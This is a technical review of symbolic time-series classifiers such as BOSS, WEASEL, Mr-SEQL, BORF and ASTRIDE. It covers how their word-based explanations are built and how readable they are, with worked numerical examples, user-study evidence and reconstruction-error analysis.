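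BOSS then finds the nearest training series. To measure distance, it adds up the squared differences in word counts, but only over words that occur in the series it is classifying. Suppose that series has the counts *aab* 2 and *abb* 1, and a training series has the same two counts plus five of *bba*, perhaps because someone switched on the recorder before attaching the sensor. The distance is 0. If the two series swap roles, it is 25. Ignoring absent words lets BOSS overlook stretches of junk in the training data, but it also means that a match is never penalised when the new series lacks a pattern found in the training series. The full method repeats these steps for many window lengths, keeps every version whose training accuracy is at least 92% of the best, and takes a majority vote. The explanation for a label is therefore a set of votes from nearest neighbours, each found using a different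 vocabulary.

Schäfer and Leser (2017), in *Fast and Accurate Time Series Classification with WEASEL*, replaced the vote with one weighted list of words. They also used the class labels to make the letters. BOSS keeps the slowest waves whether or not they differ between classes. WEASEL divides the variance between classes by the variance within them for each real or imaginary part, and keeps the parts with the highest ratios. It then places the breakpoints where they best separate the classes. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements by actors who either draw and aim a replica gun or only point a finger, the best separator is the imaginary part of coefficient 3. A procedure that kept only the first one or two coefficients would have discarded it.

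WEASEL puts words from many window lengths into the same bag and labels each with its length. It also counts pairs of neighbouring words, which restores a little of the order that a bag loses. In Schäfer and Leser's illustration, the single word *db* at window length 50 is typical of one class, and the pair *aa ca* at length 75 is typical of the other. Four possible letters in each of four positions make 256 possible words, but pairs of these words at 256 window lengths make about 16.8 million possible features. WEASEL reduces the features that occur in the data to between roughly 10,000 and 100,000 with a chi-squared test, which checks whether a feature is more frequent in one class than chance would explain. Logistic regression then gives each remaining feature a weight, and the classifier adds up the weights of those present. The arithmetic is as simple as in SAX-VSM, but a person can't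 check a sum with thousands of terms by eye.

### Pieces of words and stretched windows

SAX-VSM treats *abbc* and *abbb* as unrelated words, although they share three letters. Mr-SEQL, the classifier of Le Nguyen and colleagues, can use a shared piece such as *abb* as a feature in its own right. Its core is SEQL, an older algorithm for DNA and text that one of the group, Georgiana Ifrim, had helped to design. Any unbroken run of letters within a SAX or SFA word can become a feature. (For SFA, the program first tags each letter with its position, so that the two *b*s in *dabb* count as different symbols.)

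SEQL fits a linear model with two classes, +1 and −1. If $x_i$ records which runs of letters occur in training series $i$ and $y_i$ is its class, SEQL looks for coefficients $\beta$ that make

$$\sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i \beta^{T} x_i}\right) + C\,R(\beta)$$

as small as possible. The first part is large when the model favours the wrong class. The second penalises large coefficients, and $C$ sets how heavily.

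Le Nguyen and colleagues usually set SAX to four letters and words of sixteen letters, which allows about 5.7 billion runs, too many to test one by one. SEQL starts with all coefficients at zero. In each round it finds the run whose coefficient, if changed, would reduce the total fastest, and adjusts that coefficient. To find that run, it searches a tree that begins with single letters and adds one letter at a time. A longer run can't occur more often than the shorter runs inside it, because wherever *abbc* occurs, *abb* does too. SEQL can therefore use the series that contain *abb* to calculate an upper limit on how useful any run that extends it could be. If that limit is below the usefulness of the best run found so far, SEQL skips the whole branch.

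Mr-SEQL runs this search separately for many window lengths, starting at 16 readings and rising in steps of the square root of the series length. It then pools the chosen runs and fits a logistic regression to them. On GunPoint, the SAX-only version gave its largest positive coefficient, 0.066, to *cbaab* in windows of 42 readings, and a coefficient of 0.062 to *db* in windows of 53. The most negative coefficient, which favours the other class, was −0.061 for *bbbbbbaaa*. No single run dominates, so an accurate explanation of a decision has to include many of them.

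Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues (2024), in *Fast, Interpretable, and Deterministic Time Series Classification With a Bag-of-Receptive-Fields*, keep SAX but change the window. Their method, BORF, adds two settings from neural networks that use sliding filters. One of them, dilation, is the step between the readings in a window. At a dilation of 1 the window takes consecutive readings, and at a dilation of 2 it takes every second one, so six readings starting from the first of the twelve are 2, 3, 9, 6, 4 and 0. Their word is *aca*, a complete hump, which none of the seven ordinary windows was wide enough to show. The window reaches almost twice as far with the same number of readings, but it ignores the readings in between.

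Stride is the distance between the starts of successive windows. With a stride of 3, the program would use only windows 1, 4 and 7 of the table and get *abc*, *cba* and *cba*, with no word for the peak. Spinnato and colleagues keep the stride at 1 in their standard setting, which combines several window lengths, dilations and word lengths with a three-letter alphabet. They treat a window as flat if its standard deviation is at most 15% of the whole series' standard deviation.

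BORF also computes the segment averages faster than earlier programs, which averaged each window separately. With windows half as long as the series, their work grew with the square of the series length. BORF computes running averages once and reuses them. The procedure has no random steps, so the same training data always gives the same words and counts. Spinnato and colleagues consider this important because several rival methods presented as interpretable use random sampling and can give a different explanation on each run. A linear classifier then weights the counts.

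### From a word's weight back to the curve

A list of weighted words is already an explanation of sorts, but most people will want to see where the words occur on the curve. A program can show this because it keeps a record of which window produced each word. For each word, it finds every window where the word occurs and adds the word's weight to the readings in that window. It then colours the curve according to each reading's total.

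*acb* has a weight of 1.60 for the twelve readings and the class "normal". Senin and Malinchik subtract the weight of a word that belongs to another class, so *abc* has −0.48, and *cba* has zero. *abc* covers readings 1 to 6. *acb* occurs in two overlapping windows, readings 2 to 7 and 3 to 8, so the program needs a rule for the readings they share.

The simplest rule adds the weight once for every window, so readings 3 to 7 receive the 1.60 twice, even though the bag counted *acb* only once. Le Nguyen and colleagues divide a feature's coefficient by the number of places where it occurs, which would give each of the two windows 0.80. Spinnato and colleagues let a word add its weight to a reading only once, however many of its windows overlap there, and then multiply the whole map by a constant so that its total equals the total contribution of the words present. Applied to the same weights,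 the three rules give these scores:

| Reading | Add for every window | Divide among windows | Count once, then rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 3 to 6 | 2.71 | 1.12 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 3.19 | 1.60 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 9 to 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curve peaks at reading 5, with a value of 9, but all three maps are strongest at reading 7, on the way down. The model gave weight to two words, one peak-shaped and one rising (*abc*). Reading 7 is brightest because the peak-shaped word covers it, while *abc*, which has a negative weight, stops at reading 6. The brightest colour therefore does not mean that the model gave the most weight to the seventh reading itself.

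Because the windows overlap, readings in the middle of a series also fall in more windows than those at the ends. The first reading is in only one window, while the sixth is in six. Even if every window had a different word with the same positive weight, each of the three rules would colour the middle more strongly than the ends.

Rescaling can also reverse the sign of every score when words cover stretches of different lengths. Suppose one word contributes +1 and covers 4 readings, and another contributes −0.8 and covers 10 others. Together they contribute 0.2, but the scores on the map add up to 4 × 1 − 10 × 0.8 = −4. Correcting the total means multiplying every score by −0.05, so readings that supported the class now appear to count against it.

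The map's resolution depends on the method. A Mr-SEQL feature can be narrower than its window. For example, *cbaab* is five letters of a sixteen-letter word that represents 42 readings, so it covers about 13 of them. For a dilated BORF window, the map colours only the readings the window used. An SFA word can be located only to its whole window. Le Nguyen and colleagues knew of no good way to draw such features and left SFA out of their plots.

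On familiar datasets, the colours mark sensible features. Senin and Malinchik's map of a CBF cylinder highlights the sudden rise, plateau and sudden drop that define the class. On GunPoint, their method and Mr-SEQL both highlight the extra movement of drawing the gun and the small dip that occurs when an actor without one lowers the hand too far. The two methods weight words differently, so their agreement is decent evidence that the projection finds real differences between classes. But researchers already knew what separated those classes, and a map can match a known difference without showing what drove the model's output for a particular series.

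The map also doesn't show what would happen if a reading changed. In window 3, the last segment average is −0.42 after normalisation, just above the breakpoint. Lowering the eighth reading from 5 to 4.9 moves the average below the breakpoint, which changes the window's word from *acb* to *aca*. The bag gains a new word and the colour at reading 8 disappears. Larger changes elsewhere in the series would leave every word unchanged.

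A word that does not occur in a series can still affect the prediction, though it cannot be marked on the curve. Spinnato and colleagues use SHAP, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature, and a count of zero can contribute like any other. In one CBF example, the absence of the gradually rising word *abbc* pushed the model towards "cylinder", because bells contain that word many times. BORF therefore adds a second picture beside the coloured curve, showing the typical shape of the missing word, taken from other series in the dataset.

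## What makes a symbolic explanation readable, and do people understand it?

The argument that SAX words are readable has four premises. A small alphabet gives readers few symbols to learn. The letters run in order from low to high, so anyone who knows what *a* and *c* mean can guess *b*. A program can count a pattern and compare the counts between series. Finally, a named pattern can appear in a rule that people can check against new cases or dispute.

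The heartbeat classifier, whose counts are invented, labelled the twelve readings normal. The table gives four explanations of that prediction, all starting from the same weights.

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Attribution curve | −0.48 at reading 1, 0.32 at reading 2, 1.12 at readings 3 to 6, 1.60 at reading 7, 0.80 at reading 8, 0 at readings 9 to 12 |
| Weighted words | *acb* has a weight of 1.60 for normal; *abc* has a weight of 0.48 for abnormal |
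| Rule | If a series contains *acb*, it is normal |
| Plain sentence | The model labelled the beat normal because part of it climbs to a peak and then falls part of the way back |

The explanations get easier to read from top to bottom, and they lose information on the way. The weighted words no longer show where in the series the peak is. The rule drops the weights too, and so it is sometimes wrong about the classifier. A series that contains *acb*, *abc* and *cab* once each satisfies the rule, but the classifier labels it abnormal, because the two words typical of abnormal beats outweigh the one typical of normal beats. Working through the two cosine similarities gives the exact rule. A series is normal if

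$$n_{acb} > 0.92\,n_{cab} + 0.40\,n_{abc}$$

where each $n$ is the count of a word. Most people would find that harder to use than the short rule, and this classifier has only three words with any weight at all.

### Few letters, many words

A reader has to learn words as well as letters, and there are far more words. Three letters in three positions make 27 possible words, while four letters in sixteen positions, the usual setting of Mr-SEQL, make about 4.3 billion. Training selects only a small fraction of the possible words, but WEASEL still keeps at least about 10,000 features. In *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes*, Le Naour, Agoua and colleagues (2023) say that the many-window version of SEQL uses so many representations that the classification is hard to interpret.

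Even a short list of symbolic features can be hard to interpret. Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Time Series Classification using All-Subsequence Learning and Symbolic Representations*, print ten of the features their classifier selected for GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements. The ten come from windows of four different lengths, all cut into sixteen segments, so one letter covers about 3.3 readings in the longest windows and 1.25 in the shortest. Two of the features, *db* and *ddddb*, come from the same window length and each have a coefficient of 0.062. But *ddddb* contains *db*, so both coefficients count for a movement with the longer run, and a reader who looks up only one will underestimate how much that shape counted.

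Another feature on the list is a long run of *b*s followed by *cdddd*. Most people would probably have to sketch it to see a stretch just below average and then a jump. The groups that build these classifiers also draw the words, by colouring the matching parts of the curve, but this helps only readers who can read graphs. *INSIGHTS* (2026), a study of how well people can work out a predictor's behaviour from example plots, recruited science and engineering students and still began by explaining the plot and asking a question to check that they had understood it.

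### What a letter tells the reader

The best argument that symbols are readable is that the letters have an order. Schwenke and Atzmueller give the letters evenly spaced values to preserve that order. They also keep the alphabet small to help the reader, but warn that data in which small changes matter needs a large alphabet.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023) also wrote a shorter paper with a broader aim, *Making Time Series Embeddings More Interpretable in Deep Learning*. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its input, and they are often easier to interpret for words than for time series. The researchers' criteria for closing this gap call for higher-level features in symbolic form, and they examine SAX for the trend and SFA for the frequencies.

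SFA letters are also ordered, but few readers could picture what the order represents. The letter *d* might mean that the imaginary part of the third frequency coefficient is large, which doesn't mean that the curve is high at any particular point. In 2018, Le Nguyen and colleagues knew of no results on whether people could interpret SFA sequences.

In SAX, "high" means high only relative to the series or window that the program normalised. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* describes clinical software that checks whether care follows medical guidelines. It uses more familiar terms, called "temporal abstractions", such as "moderate anemia for three weeks". A doctor can tell from this phrase which substance was low, roughly how low, and for how long. The types of abstraction include states (high, low) and gradients (increasing, decreasing, stable),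 and the software derives them from the raw measurements using medical knowledge. A doctor could not get the same information from the SAX word *aab* without the window length, the mean and the standard deviation. Even with them, the boundary between *a* and *b* comes from the normal curve and has no medical meaning.

### When are two patterns the same?

Counting patterns is useful only if stretches with the same word share something the reader cares about. Under the settings used earlier, the readings 4, 3, 7, 9, 8, 6 and the readings 1, 6, 9, 7, 5, 9 both have the word *acb*. The plain sentence in the table fits the first stretch, which climbs to a peak and then falls part of the way back, but the second ends on a sharp rise to its highest value. Both stretches get a *b* at the end because SAX keeps only the average of the last two readings, which is 7 in each case.

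Le Naour and colleagues regard this as the main limit of SAX. A program can highlight where a word matched in a given series, so a single decision is open to inspection. But several stretches can share a word, and nobody can therefore reconstruct from the word what shape the model learned. They go on to set five requirements for a symbolic representation that people can interpret, intended for symbols that a network learns. SAX and SFA meet some of them:

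| Requirement | SAX on a whole series | SAX words from windows | SFA words from windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited set of symbols, common to all positions | Yes | Yes | Same letters, but different ranges at each position |
| Each symbol belongs to a stretch of the series, in the original order | Yes | Yes, until the bag discards the order | True of words, not of letters |
| Symbols convert back into a curve | Flat steps | Flat steps | A smoothed curve |
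| The same shape gets the same symbols wherever it occurs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adjustable level of detail | Word length | Window and word length | Number of waves kept |

The fourth requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose the twelve readings start one step earlier, so that a −1 appears at the start and the final −1 drops off. The curve has moved by one reading, but its word changes from *bdca* to *adda* because the segment boundaries now fall in different places. Sliding windows solve this by trying every starting point, which is also why they produce so many words.

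Le Naour and colleagues based the requirements on their own reasoning about what an interpreter needs, not on experiments with readers. The requirements are still a useful checklist, because a representation that fails one will mislead people in a predictable way.

### Two cases with expert readers

Le Nguyen and colleagues tried their method on data from FLUXNET, a worldwide network of sites that measure, among other things, how much carbon an ecosystem releases each day through respiration. The task was to tell from a year of these values whether a site has a temperate climate. They trained on 65 sites and tested on 31.

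Their SAX classifier misclassified ten sites, an error rate of 0.32. Nearest-neighbour classification with dynamic time warping, a distance that stretches or compresses the time axis to find the best match, misclassified about seven, an error rate of 0.22. A difference of three sites is too small to show which method is better. The SFA-based classifiers did worse than labelling every site non-temperate, which would have misclassified 14 sites. WEASEL misclassified about 15 and BOSS 18.

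The highlighted parts of the curve fell mainly in two spans. At temperate sites they covered roughly the second to fourth months, when buds open and carbon exchange shifts. At non-temperate sites they covered the sixth to ninth months, when temperate sites peak and then decline but non-temperate sites do not. Le Nguyen and colleagues concluded that this generally matches established ecological knowledge. The match is encouraging, but they judged it themselves after seeing the map, and the two spans together cover about half the year, so some known seasonal event was likely to fall inside them. The SAX letters also contributed little to the explanation, since the account of the case refers to months and curves and mentions no SAX words. The result was meaningful because the highlighted parts could be matched to times of year, and a bag of patterns lacks that timing until a program projects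 the weights back onto the curve.

The same case has a warning about readable output in general. A rival method produced a formula for each climate, and for non-temperate sites, with $R(t)$ as the respiration on day $t$, it was

$$R(t) = 4.9\,R(t-4) + 2.2$$

Anyone who knows school algebra can read this formula. Taken literally, it means that respiration grows almost fivefold every four days. Le Nguyen and colleagues interpret it more loosely, as a sign that values depend on the more distant past, but a short, clear formula can still fail to describe anything that happens at the site.

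In a more recent case from genetics, *SHISMA*, Collesei, Palmerini and colleagues (2026) measured gene activity in immune cells from the blood of eight healthy donors, six times over 15 days. They then applied BORF, the bag-of-patterns method with adjustable gaps, using the letters L, M and H for low, medium and high. For each pattern of two to four time points, their program searches for genes that tend to show the pattern and whose proteins interact in a known network. For B cells, one type of immune cell, it returned twelve groups of genes, each labelled with a pattern such as HHML.

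The method gives readers a short list with a shape attached to each entry. The groups held about 7 genes on average, compared with about 78 for a standard analysis that selects genes whose activity varies strongly over time. It is unclear how much the letters contributed to this. The protein network and a limit on group size also keep the groups small, and Collesei and colleagues tested replacements for the decision tree in their method but not for the letters. On simulated data, the program recovered exactly the genes in the planted groups, which supports the method as a whole.

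The letters are easy to misread. A note to the table of results describes them as low, medium and high expression, but the program standardises each window first, so an H can belong to a gene that is barely active. The samples came from unevenly spaced days (0, 1, 2, 5, 9 and 15), but HHML looks the same whether it covers the first five days or the last thirteen. Three genes, GDI2, RAB5B and RAB5C, appear under both HLHL and LHLH, which look like opposites even though a single series that alternates between high and low contains both, starting one time point apart.

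Even researchers who know both the method and the biology can describe a pattern inaccurately. Collesei and colleagues describe three genes involved in processing RNA as constantly increasing over time, but the pattern for that group, LMHM, falls at the end. Perhaps the average curve does rise and the pattern reflects only some donors, but the description still doesn't match the pattern.

### What people have been tested on

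No published experiment seems to have tested what people understand from SAX words. Rojat and colleagues found in 2021 that most explanation methods for time series address developers and ignore how an end user would receive the explanation. This neglect persists in work on symbols. *Evaluating Higher-Level and Symbolic Features in Deep Learning on Time Series* (Schwenke, Stückemann and Atzmueller, 2025) measures performance on a large set of datasets but argues for the benefit to explanation without measuring it.

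The closest evidence on rules comes from signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how values change over time. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the example $\Box_{[t_1,t_2]}(x<10)$, which means $x$ is always below 10 between times $t_1$ and $t_2$. The paper recommends this logic for interpretable models partly because its expressions are easy to turn into ordinary language.

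Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested that kind of claim with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with rules for how the blue team must move, and had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or could not be satisfied. Participants received instructions and practice questions with feedback beforehand, and they earned money for correct answers.

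Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that the rules did so could expect to be right 50% of the time. Participants leaned towards that answer, and did well on rules that guaranteed a win and badly on rules that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Some saw the rules as formulas, others as indented English text or a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference.

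Judging every plan that a rule permits is harder than checking whether a heartbeat contains *acb*, so the 45% is only weak evidence about SAX words. But it is evidence against the idea that a rule is understandable because someone can translate it into English. In an earlier experiment that Siu and colleagues cite, students of a specification language called Z identified its symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. A reader of SAX could likewise learn quickly that *c* means high and still misjudge what a rule with five words implies.

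Researchers have compared text with graphs in hospitals. Law, Freer and colleagues, in *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, recruited 40 nurses and doctors from neonatal intensive care and gave them medical scenarios with either trend graphs or summaries written by experts. The staff made better decisions with the text. A later experiment added summaries written by a computer. The Psychologist reports that human-written text again led to better decisions than graphs, while computer-written text led to decisions about as good as those made from graphs. Neither kind of text interpreted the data clinically. A review of 20 studies, *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance*, likewise found no improvement in decisions with computer-generated summaries compared with graphs.

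Text can work better than plotted curves, but the advantage probably came from the experts' choice of what to mention. SAX assigns a letter to every segment, whether or not it matters. A classifier's weights pick out the words that separate the classes in the training data, which may differ from what a nurse needs to know.

Asking people whether an explanation helped is a weaker test. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports such a test of two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction. Participants said LIME helped them understand the prediction in 86 of 200 cases and SHAP in 82. Without any explanation, they said they understood it in 7. Such self-reports can be as unreliable as the participants' confidence in the ECG200 test of written rules.

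Existing experimental designs would be enough to test SAX words properly. *Distributed intelligent interactive visualization and exploration* compared KNAVE-II, a program for exploring patient records through clinical abstractions, with paper charts and a spreadsheet. A small group of clinicians answered the same queries in a crossover design, so each person served as their own comparison. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) recorded accuracy, response time and how easy people found the explanation. It excluded the substantial share of participants who failed the practice questions, and acknowledged that this may have raised the accuracy. In a study of SAX, the people who fail the practice questions might be the most informative group.

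### Scores that stand in for readers

Researchers often measure the explanation itself rather than how well people understand it. *Explaining Deep Learning Time Series Classification Models* (2023) fits decision trees to a network and evaluates them by accuracy, fidelity, number of nodes and depth. It suggests from these results that the method improves interpretability and trust, but it did not measure trust.

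Schwenke and Atzmueller state the assumption behind such scores, that simpler series are easier for people to access. Their simplest score counts trend shifts, the points where the slope of a series changes. The twelve readings have eight trend shifts. Joining the four letters of *bdca* with straight lines gives two, but drawing each letter as a flat step three readings long gives six. The score therefore depends partly on how the letters are drawn.

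They also use approximate entropy and sample entropy, which measure how often similar stretches remain similar one reading later. Both are low for a regular series. A cruder entropy, computed from how often each letter occurs, doesn't depend on their order. It has the same value for *abcd*, a steady rise, as for *bdca*, though the rise is much easier to describe.

Several of these scores measure nearly the same thing. Schwenke and Atzmueller shorten a series by removing points that received little attention from the transformer and filling the gaps by interpolation. The share of points removed had an average correlation of about −0.95 with trend shifts and three kinds of entropy. Interpolation almost inevitably removes bends, so agreement among the scores mostly confirms that the program deleted detail and is not independent evidence that people found the result clearer.

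Such measures are still useful because they are easy to compute and repeatable, and they can rule out an explanation with 10,000 terms before anyone wastes time on it. They can also help to choose between two explanations of the same kind that preserve the same information. But the word *bbbb*, which is short and has no trend shifts and zero entropy, would still score perfectly if the program had averaged away the only feature that mattered.

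In one experiment, Siu and colleagues did check measures of this sort against people's answers. They recorded the number of symbols in each set of rules, from 17 to 49, and how deeply the rules were nested, from two to four levels. Neither significantly predicted whether participants answered correctly. Even the shortest set had more symbols than a sixteen-letter SAX word, so length may well matter below that range.

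## How much of the signal is lost, and which settings decide it?

A program computes the reconstruction error of a SAX word by drawing each letter as a flat step and comparing the steps with the normalised series. A natural height for each step is the mean of a standard normal variable within the letter's range, which gives −1.27, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.27 for four letters. A normalised series has a variance of 1, so an error of 0.07 means that the steps fail to capture 7% of the variance.

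SAX discards information once when it averages a segment and again when it replaces the average with a letter. The two losses add up exactly. Let $x'_t$ be a normalised reading in segment $i$, $\bar{c}_i$ the segment's average and $r_i$ the height that stands for its letter. Then

$$x'_t - r_i = (x'_t - \bar{c}_i) + (\bar{c}_i - r_i)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. Within a segment, the second bracket is the same for every reading, and the first brackets sum to zero because they are deviations from the segment's own average. The cross terms therefore cancel. For $n$ readings in $w$ equal segments,

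$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{w}\sum_{t \in i}(x'_t - \bar{c}_i)^2 + \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w}(\bar{c}_i - r_i)^2$$

The first part depends only on where the segment boundaries fall, so even an unlimited alphabet can't reduce it. The second part depends on the breakpoints and heights, and the formula holds for any choice of them.

In the example of twelve readings (2, 4, 3, 7, 9, 8, 6, 5, 4, 1, 0, −1) with four segments, the squared deviations inside the segments add up to 8 in the original units, out of a total of 110. Averaging therefore loses 7.3% of the variance. With four letters, the segment averages of ±0.33 and ±1.32 happen to lie very close to the heights, and the letters lose only another 0.1%. With three letters the heights are −1.09, 0 and 1.09, and the second loss is 8.1%. Other settings give these results:

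| Segments | Lost by averaging | Lost by three letters | Total, three letters | Lost by four letters | Total, four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 14.5% | 20.7% | 35.2% | 2.5% | 17.1% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 8.1% | 15.4% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 34.5% | 0.7% | 35.2% | 8.7% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 35.4% | 110.9% | 2.9% | 78.4% |

Six segments lose twice as much through averaging as four, because two of the six pairs of readings (3, 7 and 4, 1) straddle a jump, while the four segments of three readings happen to fit the curve. Twelve segments involve no averaging and give the word *bcbdddcccaaa*, which takes three times as much storage as the four-segment word *bdca* and has exactly the same error. An extra letter can also increase the error. With three segments, the first average is exactly zero, which matches the middle height of the three-letter alphabet,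 but the four-letter alphabet has no height at zero. Two segments with three letters lose more than a flat line at the mean, which would lose 100%.

These reversals come from using a single short series. Over many series, larger settings do help, and Combettes and colleagues found that SAX's error fell as words got longer. But nobody can tell from the settings alone how much of the signal a particular word has lost. The program can calculate both parts for each series, and an explanation could report them beside the word.

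### A spike that leaves no trace

The loss from averaging matters most when a short event decides the class. Suppose the third segment of the example holds 5, 15, −5 instead of 6, 5, 4. The series now has a much larger swing than any other in it, but the segment's average is still 5. The mean of the series stays at 4, and the standard deviation rises from 3.03 to about 5.07. The word is still *bdca*. Averaging now discards 67% of the variance, and a reader who sees only the word could not tell the two series apart.

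Long segments represent heartbeats poorly because the tallest deflection in an electrocardiogram is also among the briefest. A one-reading spike of height $h$ in a segment of $m$ readings raises the average by $h/m$, and an upswing followed by an equal downswing leaves it unchanged. Averaging can therefore give differently shaped segments the same symbol. For this reason, *TiVy* (2025), which summarises large collections of series in pictures, takes the general idea of discretisation from SAX but groups stretches by shape.

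### How good are the letters?

For a single value drawn from the standard normal curve, SAX's equally likely letters leave an error of about 0.21 with an alphabet of three, 0.14 with four and 0.055 with eight. The lowest possible error with four letters is about 0.12, which the Lloyd–Max quantiser achieves by placing its breakpoints at −0.98, 0 and 0.98. Each of its two outer letters covers about 16% of values, compared with 25% in SAX.

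With SAX's breakpoints, the two outer letters account for about 87% of the error. The letter *d*, for example, covers everything above 0.67, so a slight rise to 0.7 and an extreme one to 2.5 get the same letter. This is a problem for explanations because an unusual height is often what a reader wants to know about. Wider inner ranges would represent extremes more accurately but would use the letters less evenly.

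In practice, SAX doesn't use its letters evenly, because it applies the breakpoints to segment averages, which vary less than the readings. The variance of the averages is 1 minus the share lost by averaging, or about 0.93 in the example. If the readings are independent noise, the standard deviation of an average of $m$ readings is $1/\sqrt{m}$. *Creating a level playing field for all symbols in a discretization* (Butler and Kazakov, 2012) measured this shrinkage on simulated data. For noise, the standard deviation fell to 0.71 with two readings per segment and 0.23 with twenty. For a slow sine wave, it was still above 0.99 with twenty.

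If each segment contains twenty readings of noise, *a* and *d* together should appear in about one segment in 400, although they are meant to cover half. The word would be almost entirely *b*s and *c*s, so the series would look calm even if its readings vary widely.

Butler and Kazakov also tested twelve real recordings. An exchange rate kept nearly all its spread at twenty readings per segment (0.99), while a heart-rate series recorded after an epileptic seizure kept very little (0.07). With a five-letter alphabet, the letter frequencies they report imply that all but two of the heart-rate series' 360 segments received the same letter. Autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby readings to resemble each other, accounted for about 90% of the differences in how much spread the recordings lost. Averaging works well on a series whose neighbouring values are similar, which was the original argument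 for using it.

Their remedy is to normalise the averages a second time before assigning letters. They tried it on the twelve recordings with four segment lengths and two alphabet sizes, making 96 combinations. In 80 of them, the letter frequencies were at least as close to equal as with ordinary SAX. The frequencies passed a statistical test for equality in 29 combinations, compared with 4 for ordinary SAX.

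Normalising a second time, after averaging, makes the letters appear more evenly but does not recover what averaging discarded. The averages of the heart-rate series have a standard deviation of 0.07, so they hold less than half a percent of its variance. The second normalisation spreads five letters over that remainder, so *e* begins only about 0.06 standard deviations above the mean of the original series. A reader would see large swings between *a* and *e* where the averaged heart rate hardly moved. Rescaling each series by its own factor also breaks the guarantee that MINDIST never exceeds the true distance, unless the program scales the distances back.

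### Does the normal curve fit?

Lin and colleagues supported the normal-curve assumption by plotting 128 consecutive readings from each of eight time series. The plots were close to the straight lines that normal data would give. But they show individual readings, whereas SAX applies its breakpoints to averages. Combettes and colleagues tested the averages for normality, and all 86 datasets failed.

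That result shows that the normality assumption is false, but not that it does much harm. The typical dataset in that study has hundreds of series, each with many segments, and a test on thousands of averages will reject normality for departures too small to matter. *Distribution Agnostic Symbolic Representations for Time Series Dimensionality Reduction* drops the assumption. It derives its breakpoints from the data and does not require all letters to be equally likely. Finding out whether such changes help requires experiments that compare methods on the same data.

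### Small changes that alter the word

A shift of one reading can change a word, and it can also change how much averaging discards. The table moves readings from the start of the example to its end, which leaves the mean and the standard deviation as they were:

| Readings moved to the end | Word | Lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | bdca | 7.3% |
| One | cdba | 24.2% |
| Two | ddaa | 40.6% |
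| Three | dcab | 7.3% |

After three moves, the boundaries fall between the same readings as at the start, and the word is *bdca* with its first letter moved to the end. After one or two moves, the words are different and the loss is three to six times as large. The position of the boundaries matters as much here as the number of segments.

*ABBA* (Elsworth and Güttel, 2020) shows how fixed segment boundaries can mislead an anomaly detector. The reference series is a sine wave with a period of 25 readings, cut into segments of five, so every wave gets the same five letters. In a second series, a flat line of 22 readings replaces one whole wave. The waves after the flat line are normal, but they start three readings early relative to the segment boundaries and so get different letters. The detector compares how often each string of letters occurs in the two series, so it keeps reporting high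 anomaly scores long after the flat line ends.

Breakpoints cause the same problem vertically. With three segments and four letters, the example's word is *cda*, and the first segment's average exactly equals the series mean. Lowering the first reading from 2 to 1.9 pushes that average just below the mean, which changes the word to *bda* and lowers the step representing the first four readings by about two units.

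Such flips become more common as the alphabet grows. Suppose the averages follow a standard normal distribution and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs each one. About 8% of letters would change with an alphabet of four and about 22% with an alphabet of ten. If letters changed independently, 29% of four-letter words would change with the smaller alphabet and 63% with the larger. A larger alphabet makes the steps follow the curve more closely but makes the word less repeatable.

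Similarity search tolerates flips between neighbouring letters because MINDIST sets the distance between them to zero. A bag of patterns doesn't tolerate them, so a little noise can split one pattern across several entries, each with its own weight. A surrogate's rule about *cda* would also stop applying to a patient if a shift too small to see changed one of the letters.

### Fitting the boundaries and ranges to the data

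ASTRIDE, the method of Combettes and colleagues, replaces both of SAX's fixed grids. It normalises all series in a dataset and stacks them, so that each instant has one value from every series. A change-point algorithm then looks for the $w - 1$ boundaries that minimise the squared distance between the readings and their segment averages. This squared distance is the first part of the reconstruction error, summed over the dataset. All series get the same boundaries, so the third letter refers to the same stretch of time in every series.

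ASTRIDE pools the segment averages of all training series and places the breakpoints so that each letter covers an equal share of them. Like SAX, it aims for equally common letters, but without assuming that the averages follow a normal curve. Each letter's height is the mean of the segment averages assigned to it.

One series of 448 readings from the Meat dataset is nearly flat for the first 250 readings and then has two peaks, at around readings 280 and 330. With four segments and four letters, SAX cuts it every 112 readings and produces *bbdb*, which merges the peaks. ASTRIDE uses segments of 266, 47, 40 and 95 readings and produces *bcda*, with a letter for each peak. A reader of *bcda* has to know the segment lengths, because the *b* covers more than half the series and the *d* less than a tenth. Boundaries shared across series help only with events that happen at about the same time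 in most of them, so a spike that can appear anywhere would get no boundary of its own.

ASTRIDE also introduces a new edit distance between words, which is the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. The weight of a substitution is the difference between the two letters' heights, so neighbouring letters are a small distance apart instead of being treated as equal. Before comparing two words, the program repeats each letter in proportion to the length of its segment.

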